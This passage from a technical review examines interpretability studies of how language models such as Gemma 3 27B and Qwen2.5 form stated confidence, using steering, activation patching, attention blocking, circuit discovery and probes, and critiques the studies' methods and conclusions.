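The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, on TriviaQA questions. The researchers collected the model's answers, then put each question and answer into a new prompt, followed by a newline and a request to choose one of ten confidence classes without reasoning. The classes ran from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Each class begins with a different token, so the logits at the prompt's final colon show which class the model chooses. The model got 77% of the questions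 right, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

In these experiments, the model reads an answer that it wrote earlier. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the hidden state at the newline is the same as if the model had just written the answer. That is true only if all the preceding text is the same, but the prompt that produced the answers, unlike the one in the experiments, began with the confidence instructions. Confidence ratings from the two prompts had a correlation of 0.63. The experiments therefore test whether a confidence signal forms before the model is asked for its confidence. It is plausible that the signal forms while the model is answering, but the experiments don't test this directly.

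### Steering at the newline after the answer

To make a steering vector, Kumaran and colleagues took 25 trials that the model rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it rated "No chance", and subtracted the average hidden states:

$$v = \mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}}, \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

They scaled $v$ to 3% of the typical length of a hidden state at that layer and set $\alpha$ to 2 or 5 to raise confidence, or to −2 or −5 to lower it. The model had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the vector doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

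Adding the vector at the newline after the answer raised stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon, where the model states its confidence, worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the newline or at the first token of the answer. It worked at the last token of the answer, but that result is harder to interpret because the hidden state there also represents part of the answer.

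If the just-in-time hypothesis is right, changing the newline should have little effect, because there is no confidence signal there yet. The signal also has an effect at the newline in earlier layers than at the colon, which fits retrieval.

Kumaran and colleagues report that their interventions kept the hidden states within their natural range, but their figures support this only for the weaker setting. At the stronger setting, $\alpha = 5$, the steered and original hidden states at the newline had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994, whereas 90% of pairs of ordinary trials fell between 0.998 and 1.000. But changes of about the same size at the next token had no effect on confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect at the newline.

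### Restoring, removing and swapping hidden states

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Kumaran and colleagues began by destroying the information about the answer. In 200 high-confidence trials, they replaced the vectors that enter the first layer for the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, and stated confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored a single hidden state from the intact run, at one token and one layer, and measured

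$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{intact} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence. For example, if confidence were 0.95 in the intact run and 0.05 in the corrupted one, restoring the newline would raise it from 0.05 to about 0.27. Restoring the next token recovered none of the lost confidence, while restoring the final colon recovered almost all of it, but only in layers after 30. The result for the colon is nearly guaranteed because the model computes its output from the last hidden state at that token.

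A quarter of the effect is a lot for one vector when everything else in the run still reflects a corrupted answer. Most of the effect remains unexplained, and Kumaran and colleagues accept that other mechanisms probably contribute.

Patching tests whether a hidden state is enough to restore a behaviour, while mean ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The researchers replaced the newline's hidden state with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the choice of confidence class, most strongly at layer 25. Ablating the colon had an effect after layer 30, and ablating the token after the newline had no effect.

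These results could still arise if the newline's hidden state held only the content of the answer. To test this, the researchers ran a swap experiment, in which they replaced the newline's hidden state in one trial with the one from a trial of matched length but a different question. Putting a low-confidence trial's hidden state into a high-confidence trial lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between trials with similar confidence controlled for the disruption that any foreign hidden state causes. The effect relative to this control was largest at layer 26.

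The swap shows that the hidden state at the newline contains something that applies across questions and helps determine the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this is confidence itself and not just features of the content that correlate with it. The swap doesn't quite establish that, because the newline may hold only an input to the confidence estimate. For example, if it encoded only that the answer is an obscure name, and the model converted obscurity into low confidence at later tokens, moving that hidden state to another trial would lower confidence there too.

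### Blocking attention between tokens

Information moves from one token to another only through attention, so researchers can trace its route by setting the attention weights between two chosen tokens to zero. Kumaran and colleagues did this with the original prompt and with a much shorter one that asks for a digit from 0 to 9. The table shows how often blocking attention changed the stated confidence.

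| Prompt | Attention blocked | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | From the final colon to the token after the newline (control) | about 10% |
| Short | From the final colon to the question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | From the final colon to the newline | about 21% |
| Short | From the newline to the answer | about 20% |
| Long | From all later tokens to the newline | 20% |
| Long | From all later tokens to the answer | 70% |
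| Long | From all later tokens except the newline to the answer | 40% |

In the short prompt, the model's rating relies on the final colon's attention to the newline, but doesn't require the colon to attend to the question or answer. Blocking attention from the newline to the answer had the most effect at layers 22 to 28, and from the colon to the newline at layers 30 to 36. The signal thus appears to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the colon. The effects are modest, since blocking an irrelevant token already changed about 10% of ratings.

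With the long prompt, blocking only the colon's attention to the newline had no effect. More than a hundred tokens lie between the two, and the information can reach the colon through them.

Kumaran and colleagues say that these experiments rule out just-in-time computation. The experiments make it unlikely at the final colon, but the tokens of the request could also attend to the answer and evaluate it. When only the newline could attend to the answer, 40% of ratings changed instead of 70% (last two rows of the table), so the newline passes on a large part of what the model needs. But 40% is still well above the control level, which suggests that later tokens also take information directly from the answer. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant route, though not the only one. For the long prompt, "important" might be a safer word than "dominant".

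### What the signal adds to token probability

The newline might simply store how probable the answer's tokens were. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues used six measures of the answer's log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance over its tokens, and the values for the first and last token. They trained one ridge regression to predict stated confidence from these measures alone and another from the measures plus the newline's hidden state. The difference is the share of variance that only the hidden state explains:

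$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{probabilities}}$$

The six probability measures together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence, and the newline's hidden state at layer 40 explained a further 38%. The model's stated confidence therefore reflects much more than token probability.

Stated confidence predicted whether answers were right slightly less well than the mean log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of the additional 38% may reflect useful information about the answer, but some may reflect biases, such as a tendency to give high ratings to familiar names.

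The colon just before the answer provides another test. The hidden state there produces the logits for the answer's first token, so it should affect stated confidence if the model reads its confidence from the process that generates the answer. Steering, patching and ablation at that token had no effect. A probe explained about 20% of the variance in stated confidence from this token and about 75% from the newline. (The second figure is higher than the 38% above probably because the researchers tuned the regression's penalty for this comparison.)

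Kumaran and colleagues relate these results to a debate in neuroscience about human confidence. In a first-order account, confidence is read from the same signal that produced the decision, whereas in a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the decision afterwards and can detect errors in it. A model that always writes its most probable answer could hardly detect an error from token probability alone, because no alternative has a higher probability.

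Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, followed this up by asking Gemma 3 27B whether its own answers were correct. It judged 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones to be correct. Among the wrong answers, log-probability did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), but the confidence it had stated earlier did (AUROC 0.74). This supports the second-order account, although two self-assessments by one model can agree because they share a bias.

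The follow-up also complicates the idea that the newline is a cache. When the researchers corrupted the answer and then restored the newline at layer 30, the model recovered about 74% of its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. But ablating the newline alone did not reduce that ability. Ablating the last token of the answer reduced it severely in early and middle layers, and at layer 27, ablating both tokens reduced it more than ablating the answer token alone. The two tokens seem to carry overlapping versions of the same signal, which would make the newline one convenient place to read the signal rather than its only store.

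### Other prompts and models, and an exception

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main experiments with confidence stated as a number from 0 to 100, with mathematics problems, and with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They also tested Qwen 2.5 7B. In each case, interventions affected stated confidence at the newline but not at the next token. Steering was weaker in Qwen. On MMLU, the swap raised low confidence more than it lowered high confidence, perhaps because the model gives mostly high ratings on that dataset.

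Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, was a partial exception. It writes its reasoning before the final answer, and the newline follows both. When the question, reasoning and answer were all corrupted, restoring the newline recovered much of the stated confidence. Swapping the newline also shifted the stated confidence, again mostly upwards. But ablating the newline had no more effect than ablating the next token.

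In probing experiments, the hidden states contained more and more information about stated confidence as the reasoning went on. By the last token of the reasoning, they contained about as much as at the newline, so the model can apparently use the reasoning if the newline is missing. Looking for a single token that stores confidence may therefore be misleading for models that reason at length, which now include most of the strongest ones.

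### How much the rating depends on the answer

If stated confidence comes from an evaluation of the answer, it should change when the answer does. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested this in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each question they sampled up to 30 answers from the model, attached each answer to the question in turn, and compared the resulting probability distributions over confidence ratings. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

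$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\Vert\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as before.

Most divergences were close to zero, so the ratings barely changed with the answer. A measure of attention also suggested that the ratings depended much less on the answer than on the question. The researchers conclude that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model stores a careful evaluation at the newline.

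Part of the conflict may come from the test. Sampled answers to one question often mean the same thing, so confidence should stay the same across them. The test also uses a generous threshold, counting two distributions as similar if their divergence is below 0.1. Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on a rating of 9 and 10% on a rating of 8 for one answer, then splits it 60% to 40% between the same ratings for another. The divergence between these distributions is only about 0.06 with natural logarithms, so they would count as similar.

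The models also differ in how well their stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was only 0.53 for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B with a different prompt. A model with ratings so close to chance may have little evaluation to store. Kumaran and colleagues removed the answer's content altogether, a much more drastic change than substituting another plausible answer.

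Stated confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models the same answers to exam questions, either in the model's own turn or in the user's. Gemma 3 27B stated confidence about 32 percentage points higher, on average, when the answer was in its own turn. The newline's hidden state could include this information too, because the tokens that mark the speaker come before it. A signal about an answer may therefore reflect who seems to have given it, as well as how well it fits the question.

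### Components that raise stated confidence

The experiments on Gemma trace confidence from token to token, but they don't identify the attention heads and MLPs that turn it into a high or low rating. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for these components in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

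Finding the components requires a single quantity that reflects the rating and has a gradient. Zhao and colleagues chose a set $\mathcal{H}$ of high ratings (70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99) and a set $\mathcal{L}$ of low ones (0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30). With $z_c$ for the logit of the first token of rating $c$, their measure is

$$\text{TSLD} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{H}} z_c - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{L}} z_c$$

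The target-set logit difference is the average logit of the high confidence ratings minus the average logit of the low ones. If these averages are 12 and 5, the difference is 7. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, changes in this difference correlated with changes in stated confidence at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

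They then needed pairs of prompts that differ in confidence but in little else. For each question the model got wrong, they replaced its answer with the true one and kept the rest of the conversation the same. For example, Qwen gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", so they changed it to "politician" in the second prompt.

A transformer can be drawn as a graph in which each attention head or MLP is a node, and an edge runs from one component to any later component that reads its output from the residual stream. Qwen has 527,743 such edges and Llama 693,267. Patching every edge separately would take far too many runs, so the researchers estimated the effects with edge attribution patching. The score for an edge from component $a$ to component $b$ is

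$$\text{score}_{a \to b} = \big(\text{out}_a^{\text{own}} - \text{out}_a^{\text{true}}\big) \cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{\partial\, \text{TSLD}}{\partial\, \text{in}_b}\bigg|_{x_k}$$

The first factor is how much $a$'s output differs between the model's own answer and the true one. The second is how sensitive the measure is to $b$'s input, averaged over five points between the two runs.

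Averaging matters because a gradient at a single point can miss an effect. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 2, and the measure rises equally until both reach 1, then stays flat. The gradient at the end is zero, which suggests the output has no effect. The average gradient over the whole rise is 0.5, and multiplying it by the output's change of 2 gives the true effect of 1.

The highest-scoring components in Qwen were mostly MLPs in layers 24 to 35, the last third of the network. In Llama they included two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and several MLPs, including one in the final layer. Some early MLPs in Llama also scored highly, but replacing their outputs one at a time had no effect, so they probably only pass information on. Eight of Qwen's top ten components on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other question sets.

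To check the scores, Zhao and colleagues removed the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, less than 0.6% of the total.

| Model | Questions | TSLD before | TSLD after | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 10.05 | 2.13 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQOpen (search queries) | 9.68 | 2.43 | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 4.79 | 1.23 | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQOpen (search queries) | 4.55 | 1.18 | 74% |

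In the opposite test, keeping only the top edges, about 2,000 to 3,000 of them, was enough to reproduce 70% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. A small part of the network therefore accounts for most of the preference for high ratings, at least in these cases. Later attempts to improve calibration targeted the same components.

The drop after removing the edges may come partly from general damage that flattens the differences between all tokens' logits. Subtracting the low ratings' average logit from the high ratings' cancels a uniform shift but not this flattening. If the averages for high and low ratings fall from 12 and 2 to 6 and 1, the measure drops from 10 to 5, although the model still ranks high ratings above low ones. Removing 3,000 other edges that lead into the same late layers would help show how much of the drop comes from flattening.

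The measure also favours late components because it uses logits at the token where the model writes its rating. Zhao and colleagues may have found mainly the output stage, which determines whether the model writes "90" or "20", while Kumaran and colleagues traced the signal that reaches that stage. The two accounts would then be compatible, but nobody has traced both stages in one model.

### Cases in which the true answer lowers confidence

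To find the circuit, Zhao and colleagues used only the models' wrong answers for which switching to the true answer sharply lowered confidence. In other cases the switch raised confidence or made little difference, and opposite effects would have cancelled out in the average.

Selecting cases this way is a reasonable way to get a clear signal, but it affects how the circuit should be interpreted. A model that recognised the truth would be more confident in the true answer than in its own wrong one. In the selected cases the model was more confident in its wrong answer, and these cases need not be typical of overconfidence. When the researchers ran the same search on cases in which the true answer raised confidence, none of the top ten components in Qwen were among the original ten. They take this as evidence that the circuit is specific to overconfidence. It also means that the choice of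 cases largely determines which circuit the method finds.

A control experiment with Qwen on PopQA suggests that it hardly matters whether the replacement is true. Besides the true answer, Zhao and colleagues tried three replacements: a synonym of the true answer ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") and an unrelated phrase of similar length ("board game").

| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Average change in TSLD | Top ten components shared with the original search |
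|---|---|---|
| True answer | −8.50 | 10 |
| Synonym of the true answer | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase | −8.68 | 7 |

They conclude that the circuit writes high confidence in whatever answer the model gave, largely regardless of whether it is correct. Confidence still depends on the answer, since changing the answer had a very large effect.

The way cases were selected could produce much of this pattern by itself. A case qualifies only if the measure is much higher for the model's own answer than for the true one, which favours cases where the original value was unusually high. Almost any other answer would then seem low by comparison. A model should also be less confident that someone's occupation is "board game", so part of the components' output is appropriate. Running the search on questions that the model answered correctly would show whether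 the components inflate confidence in errors or contribute to high confidence in general.

### Certainty as the default

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the circuit may impose a default of high confidence. Using the same method on the same cases, they also found the circuit that Qwen uses to retrieve the answer. The two circuits shared only three of their top ten components. If a model's real uncertainty arises during retrieval, a rating produced largely by other components could easily fail to reflect it.

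Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) reached a similar view using a different method in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*. They gave Qwen3-4B short stories in which, for example, a pencil is in one of three boxes. The model should say that the pencil "is" in the third box if the story rules out the other two, and that it "might" be there if the story rules out only one. The model never has to recall a fact, so the researchers know exactly when it should be uncertain.

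Transcoder features resemble the sparse autoencoder features described earlier, but come from a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Suppressing 20 transcoder features associated with uncertainty reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero, while suppressing 20 associated with certainty left correct expressions of certainty at 100%. The model apparently writes "is" by default, and writes "might" only when a small group of uncertainty features is active enough.

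Increasing the activity of the uncertainty features can change the model's wording from "is" to "might" while barely changing its numerical confidence rating. Tripling their activity corrected 32 of 34 answers that the model had wrongly worded as certain, though it also made the model decline to answer more often. When the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, the same change corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings. In those cases, the model had given a 5 an average probability of 95% before the intervention, and the features lowered the expected rating only slightly.

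## Why stated confidence departs from the internal signal

Miao and Ungar argue that a model's stated confidence mostly doesn't reflect whatever information its hidden states contain about its accuracy. The reason they give is that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence along nearly perpendicular directions.

### The angle between accuracy and stated confidence

Besides their probe for accuracy, Miao and Ungar trained a ridge regression to predict the confidence a model states. It reads the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asks the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it is that it can solve a problem, without solving it. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, this probe explained 85% of the variance in stated confidence on held-out questions, compared with 55% for the accuracy probe. They then compared the two weight vectors using cosine similarity,

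$$\cos(w_a, w_c) = \frac{w_a \cdot w_c}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Hidden states in this model have 3,584 coordinates, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in either direction. The two probes' directions are therefore not much more alike than random ones.

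Comparing one pair of vectors could miss shared structure, because many weight vectors can predict the same quantity about equally well. Miao and Ungar therefore looked for ten directions for accuracy and ten for confidence. They compressed the hidden states to 200 dimensions, fitted a probe, removed its direction and fitted another, repeating this until they had ten. The average angle between the two sets was 76.0° to 79.6°, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1° for random sets of the same size. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its $R^2$, and removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%.

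An average over ten pairs can hide some overlap, since information about accuracy may need fewer than ten dimensions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that correctness probes in 11 models worked best when restricted to between 2 and 8 dimensions. In GPT-2, the probe's score fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. Any leftover directions would be mostly noise and pull the average angle towards the random value, so the smallest angle is a better guide. It was about 57° at layer 3 and more than 62° in later layers, compared with roughly 65° for random sets. Accuracy and stated confidence overlap slightly more than they would by chance, but they share no closely aligned direction.

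### Perpendicular directions with correlated readings

Two directions can be perpendicular even though the readings along them rise and fall together. Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates: the chance that the model is right and the confidence it will state.

| Question | First coordinate (chance of being right) | Second coordinate (stated confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 |
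| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The accuracy direction is (1, 0) and the confidence direction is (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. Across the four questions, however, the two readings have a correlation of 0.8. In general, if $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the covariance of the readings is

$$\text{Cov}(w_a \cdot h,\; w_c \cdot h) = w_a^{\top}\, \Sigma\, w_c$$

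Stated confidence may still be related to accuracy even if the directions for the two have a cosine similarity near zero. Projections onto perpendicular directions are guaranteed to be uncorrelated only if the hidden states vary equally in every direction, and those of real models don't.

If the accuracy direction $w_a$ and the stated-confidence direction $w_c$ are perpendicular, then $w_a \cdot (h + \alpha w_c) = w_a \cdot h$ for any hidden state $h$. Researchers can therefore add a multiple of $w_c$ to change stated confidence at that layer without changing the accuracy probe's reading there, although later layers may still mix the two.

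The similarity also depends on how researchers find the directions. They can subtract averages instead of fitting probes. In the example, the two questions with the higher chance of being right (C and D) differ from the other two by (0.4, 0.1) on average. The two with the higher stated confidence (B and D) differ from the others by (0.2, 0.2). For the same four questions, this method gives directions with a cosine similarity of 0.86.

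Miao and Ungar measured agreement more directly by finding the combinations of accuracy directions and confidence directions whose readings correlate most strongly across questions. This correlation was highest at layer 6, at 0.40, and was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers. By this measure the two signals are weakly related, whereas "orthogonal" suggests they are unrelated.

The choice of model also matters. The published angles come from a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and such a model may give poor ratings for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues had to exclude the same model's stated confidence from part of their study because the model used essentially two of the five labels offered, "certain" and "no idea".

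### Rating a problem with and without solving it

Miao and Ungar also compared prompts that asked only for a confidence rating with prompts that asked for a solution as well. For this comparison, they found both directions by subtracting averages, as in the example above. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the similarity between the directions started near zero and reached +0.26 at layer 21. When it also asked for a solution, the similarity was negative at all layers and reached −0.63 at layer 15.

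Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect. A similarity of −0.63 means that the change in hidden states from unconfident to confident ratings runs roughly opposite to the change from inaccurate to accurate cases. They suggest that hard problems produce strong activity related to effort, which the model treats as a sign of engagement and so rates itself too highly. They don't test this hypothesis.

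The name is misleading, because the researchers recorded the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The combined prompt asks for the rating first and the solution second, so if solving the problem interferes with the rating, the interference must happen inside the network before the model writes the first word of the solution.

Differences between the prompts could account for much of the effect. The prompt that asks only for a rating ends with "Confidence:", so at its last token the model is about to produce a number. The combined prompt ends with an instruction about the format of the final answer, several lines after the request for a rating. The next token could begin a rating, a solution or, in a base model, another instruction. The two hidden states come from different stages of different tasks, so there is little reason to expect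 them to have the same geometry.

Subtracting averages also captures any other difference between the groups. If the model gave longer problems higher ratings but solved fewer of them, problem length alone could make the similarity negative. A fairer test would put the instruction to solve the problem earlier in the prompt, end both prompts with "Confidence:", and check whether the model's ratings are higher on the problems it gets wrong.

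One behavioural result suggests interference. When Miao and Ungar steered stated confidence while the model was solving the problem, larger changes in confidence came with larger losses in accuracy. But strong steering along any of many directions can disrupt problem-solving, so this result is only weak support for the interference they describe.

### Hedging words and semantic entropy

Models also express how confident they are by hedging in ordinary sentences. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared hedging with semantic entropy on three sets of factual questions. They sampled several answers to each question and had another language model score how much doubt each answer expressed. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" gets a higher score than "Bournemouth". They call the average score verbal uncertainty.

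If models hedged whenever their answers varied in meaning, the two measures would correlate strongly. The table gives the correlations before any intervention and, in brackets, the share of questions the model declined to answer.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open (search queries) | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 (5.4%) | 0.38 (9.1%) | 0.05 (42.8%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 (1.9%) | 0.24 (6.1%) | 0.15 (15.4%) |
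| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 (3.5%) | 0.31 (8.0%) | 0.08 (37.1%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 (0.9%) | 0.49 (3.5%) | 0.59 (14.0%) |

The lowest correlations make the mismatch look larger than it is. A model that declines to answer every time has high verbal uncertainty but a semantic entropy of zero, since all its samples mean the same thing. Ji and colleagues regard these refusals as an artefact of using semantic entropy, because the model is responding appropriately to a gap in its knowledge. Refusals were common on PopQA for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which probably explains much of their near-zero correlations. They explain less of the result for Mistral, which declined far fewer questions but still had a correlation of only 0.15.

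These models rarely gave hedged answers, so their verbal uncertainty mostly reflects whether they answer at all, while semantic entropy varies by degrees. A choice between answering and declining can't closely match a graded signal, even if the model switches from one to the other at a sensible point.

The mismatch can help detect hallucinations, since an answer with high semantic entropy and no hedging is likely to be a confident error. Ji and colleagues trained a logistic regression on semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty. It detected hallucinations better than semantic entropy alone for all three smaller models on all three datasets. On PopQA, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.53 to 0.75 for Qwen2.5 7B, although verbal uncertainty alone reached 0.76 for Qwen2.5 7B. Combining the two measures improved on the better single measure by at most 0.045.

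Part of this gain comes from the scoring. Ji and colleagues counted refusals as non-hallucinations, so a measure can classify many cases correctly just by recognising refusals. This matters most on PopQA, where refusals were most common and the gains over semantic entropy were largest. Scoring only the questions the model answered would show how much the mismatch itself contributes.

The classifier can also work before the model has answered, using probes that estimate both measures from the last token of the question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's AUROC with these probes was 0.74 on TriviaQA, 0.57 on NQ-Open and 0.75 on PopQA, compared with 0.80, 0.66 and 0.76 when the measures were computed from sampled answers.

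### Errors planted in arithmetic

Ji and colleagues studied uncertainty that arises from gaps in the model's knowledge. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) instead planted errors in arithmetic problems. They generated 500 problems with two to four steps and made 900 more versions in which an earlier step contained a mistake, such as 3 + 3 in place of 3 × 3. The model had to continue from that step. They tested four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and ran one, Qwen3-4B, both with and without extended reasoning.

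A linear probe separated corrupted from clean contexts with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. This result does not seem to come from memorised problems or familiar kinds of error. Keeping all versions of a problem together in either the training or the test set changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, and the AUROC was still above 0.91 on kinds of error absent from the training data.

The models gave almost no outward sign of this. Without extended reasoning, none of them hedged in any of its 258 responses. When asked for a confidence score, they almost always gave extreme values, and answers with very high scores were wrong about as often as answers with very low ones.

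The probe didn't predict failure either. Goel and colleagues counted a failure when the model got a problem wrong with the planted error but right without it. At the layer where the probe detected errors best, its AUROC for predicting these failures was between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance. The probe had learned to recognise a fault in the text, which is different from estimating whether the final answer would be right.

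This weakens the idea that models detect their wrong answers internally but don't report them. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and the planted errors reduced accuracy by a few percentage points. A well-calibrated model should have stated low confidence throughout and lowered it only slightly when the context was corrupted. The low accuracy also means few problems could count as failures, so an AUROC near 0.5 is less certain than it looks.

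With extended reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on corrupted problems fell from 27.9% to 1.2%, while the probe worked as well as before. Goel and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap between what the model represents internally and what it outputs. But the responses averaged about 90 tokens, which is very short for this kind of model, and accuracy on clean problems also fell by more than half. A limit on response length could have cut off the reasoning before the model reached an answer.

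### Changing the format or wording of the request

The same model can state very different levels of confidence when the request changes, so any explanation of the gap has to specify how the model was asked. Ghosh and colleagues found only weak correlations between confidence expressed as a number, as a verbal label and as a choice to pass. No pair of formats came close to the threshold of 0.60 that they had registered in advance.

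The response formats explain some of this. The numerical ratings clustered near the top of the scale, and the choice between answering and passing has only two values, so there was little variation to correlate. The test also changed the type of response, which is a larger change than rewording a request.

Stated confidence was also only weakly correlated with the internal signal. Across all test questions, its correlation with the output of a probe trained to predict disagreement among sampled answers was 0.086. The questions fell into six groups, from well-known subjects to hard competition mathematics. When Ghosh and colleagues calibrated both signals separately for each model and group, the correlation rose to 0.83. They attribute most of that rise to differences in difficulty between the groups, since calibration moves both signals towards the group's accuracy. A high correlation across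 mixed datasets is therefore poor evidence that stated confidence follows the internal signal from one question to the next.

Zhao and colleagues tested rewording more narrowly, in Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA. They repeated their search for components that raise stated confidence, using three alternative requests such as "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" Between six and eight of the top ten components stayed the same. But replacing the model's wrong answer with the true one lowered its preference for high ratings by an average of 3.35 to 10.63, depending on the request, compared with 7.07 for the original wording. The different wordings seem to share most of the components, but the effect on the rating varies a lot.

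Numbers may be an especially poor format for expressing uncertainty. In the box stories that Mazzaccara and colleagues gave to Qwen3-4B, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it could choose between "is" and "might", 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it had to give a rating from 1 to 5. A model that can mark uncertainty in a sentence has some usable information about it, even if it nearly always gives the maximum rating.

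### Three explanations for the gap

Miao and Ungar describe the gap as a readout failure, in which the model has the information but doesn't use it when it states its confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) takes the same view of instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which give near-maximum ratings more than 90% of the time. This account fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the components that produce the rating are largely different from those that retrieve the answer. It also fits the difference between words and numbers in Mazzaccara and colleagues' stories.

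One possible cause of a readout failure is training that rewards models for sounding sure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work showing that reward models, which score responses during post-training, often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) provides more direct evidence by varying the reward. Qwen2.5-3B became most overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness, while rewards based on the Brier score made it well calibrated. Rewarding only correctness doesn't directly favour high confidence ratings, but it doesn't penalise them either.

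Post-training can make token probabilities overconfident as well, so the problem is not confined to the part of the network that produces confidence ratings. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) of answer probabilities rose from 0.018 to 0.262 after post-training.

Post-training can't be the only cause, because base models also state poorly calibrated confidence. On competition mathematics, Miao and Ungar measured expected calibration errors of 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 for Mistral-7B and 0.36 for Qwen2.5-7B. Base models learn from human text, whose writers seldom attach a number to their confidence and may be overconfident. It would help to follow one model through pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Zhao and colleagues propose,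 and measure the accuracy signal and the stated confidence at each stage.

The gap may also come partly from the probe. If a probe predicts mistakes by detecting that a question is about someone obscure, the link between obscurity and error is in the probe's weights, which researchers fitted to answers already marked right or wrong. The model has no such record of its own performance, so in this case it had not computed an error estimate that its stated confidence could reflect.

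Several results show that a readable signal need not affect the output. Kumaran and colleagues could decode correctness and stated confidence from tokens in Gemma 3 27B where steering had no effect. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that removing three directions from a medical model's hidden states cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% on the data used to find the directions. When the researchers found the directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Adding the directions to the hidden states did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

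Researchers would need to change the hidden state along the accuracy direction and measure both the model's answers and its stated confidence to distinguish a readout failure from an unused signal. If the answers changed but the stated confidence didn't, the model would be using the signal to answer but not to state its confidence. If neither changed, "readout failure" would be the wrong description. Miao and Ungar steer only along the confidence direction, so their experiments don't distinguish these cases.

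### Evidence that stated confidence tracks accuracy

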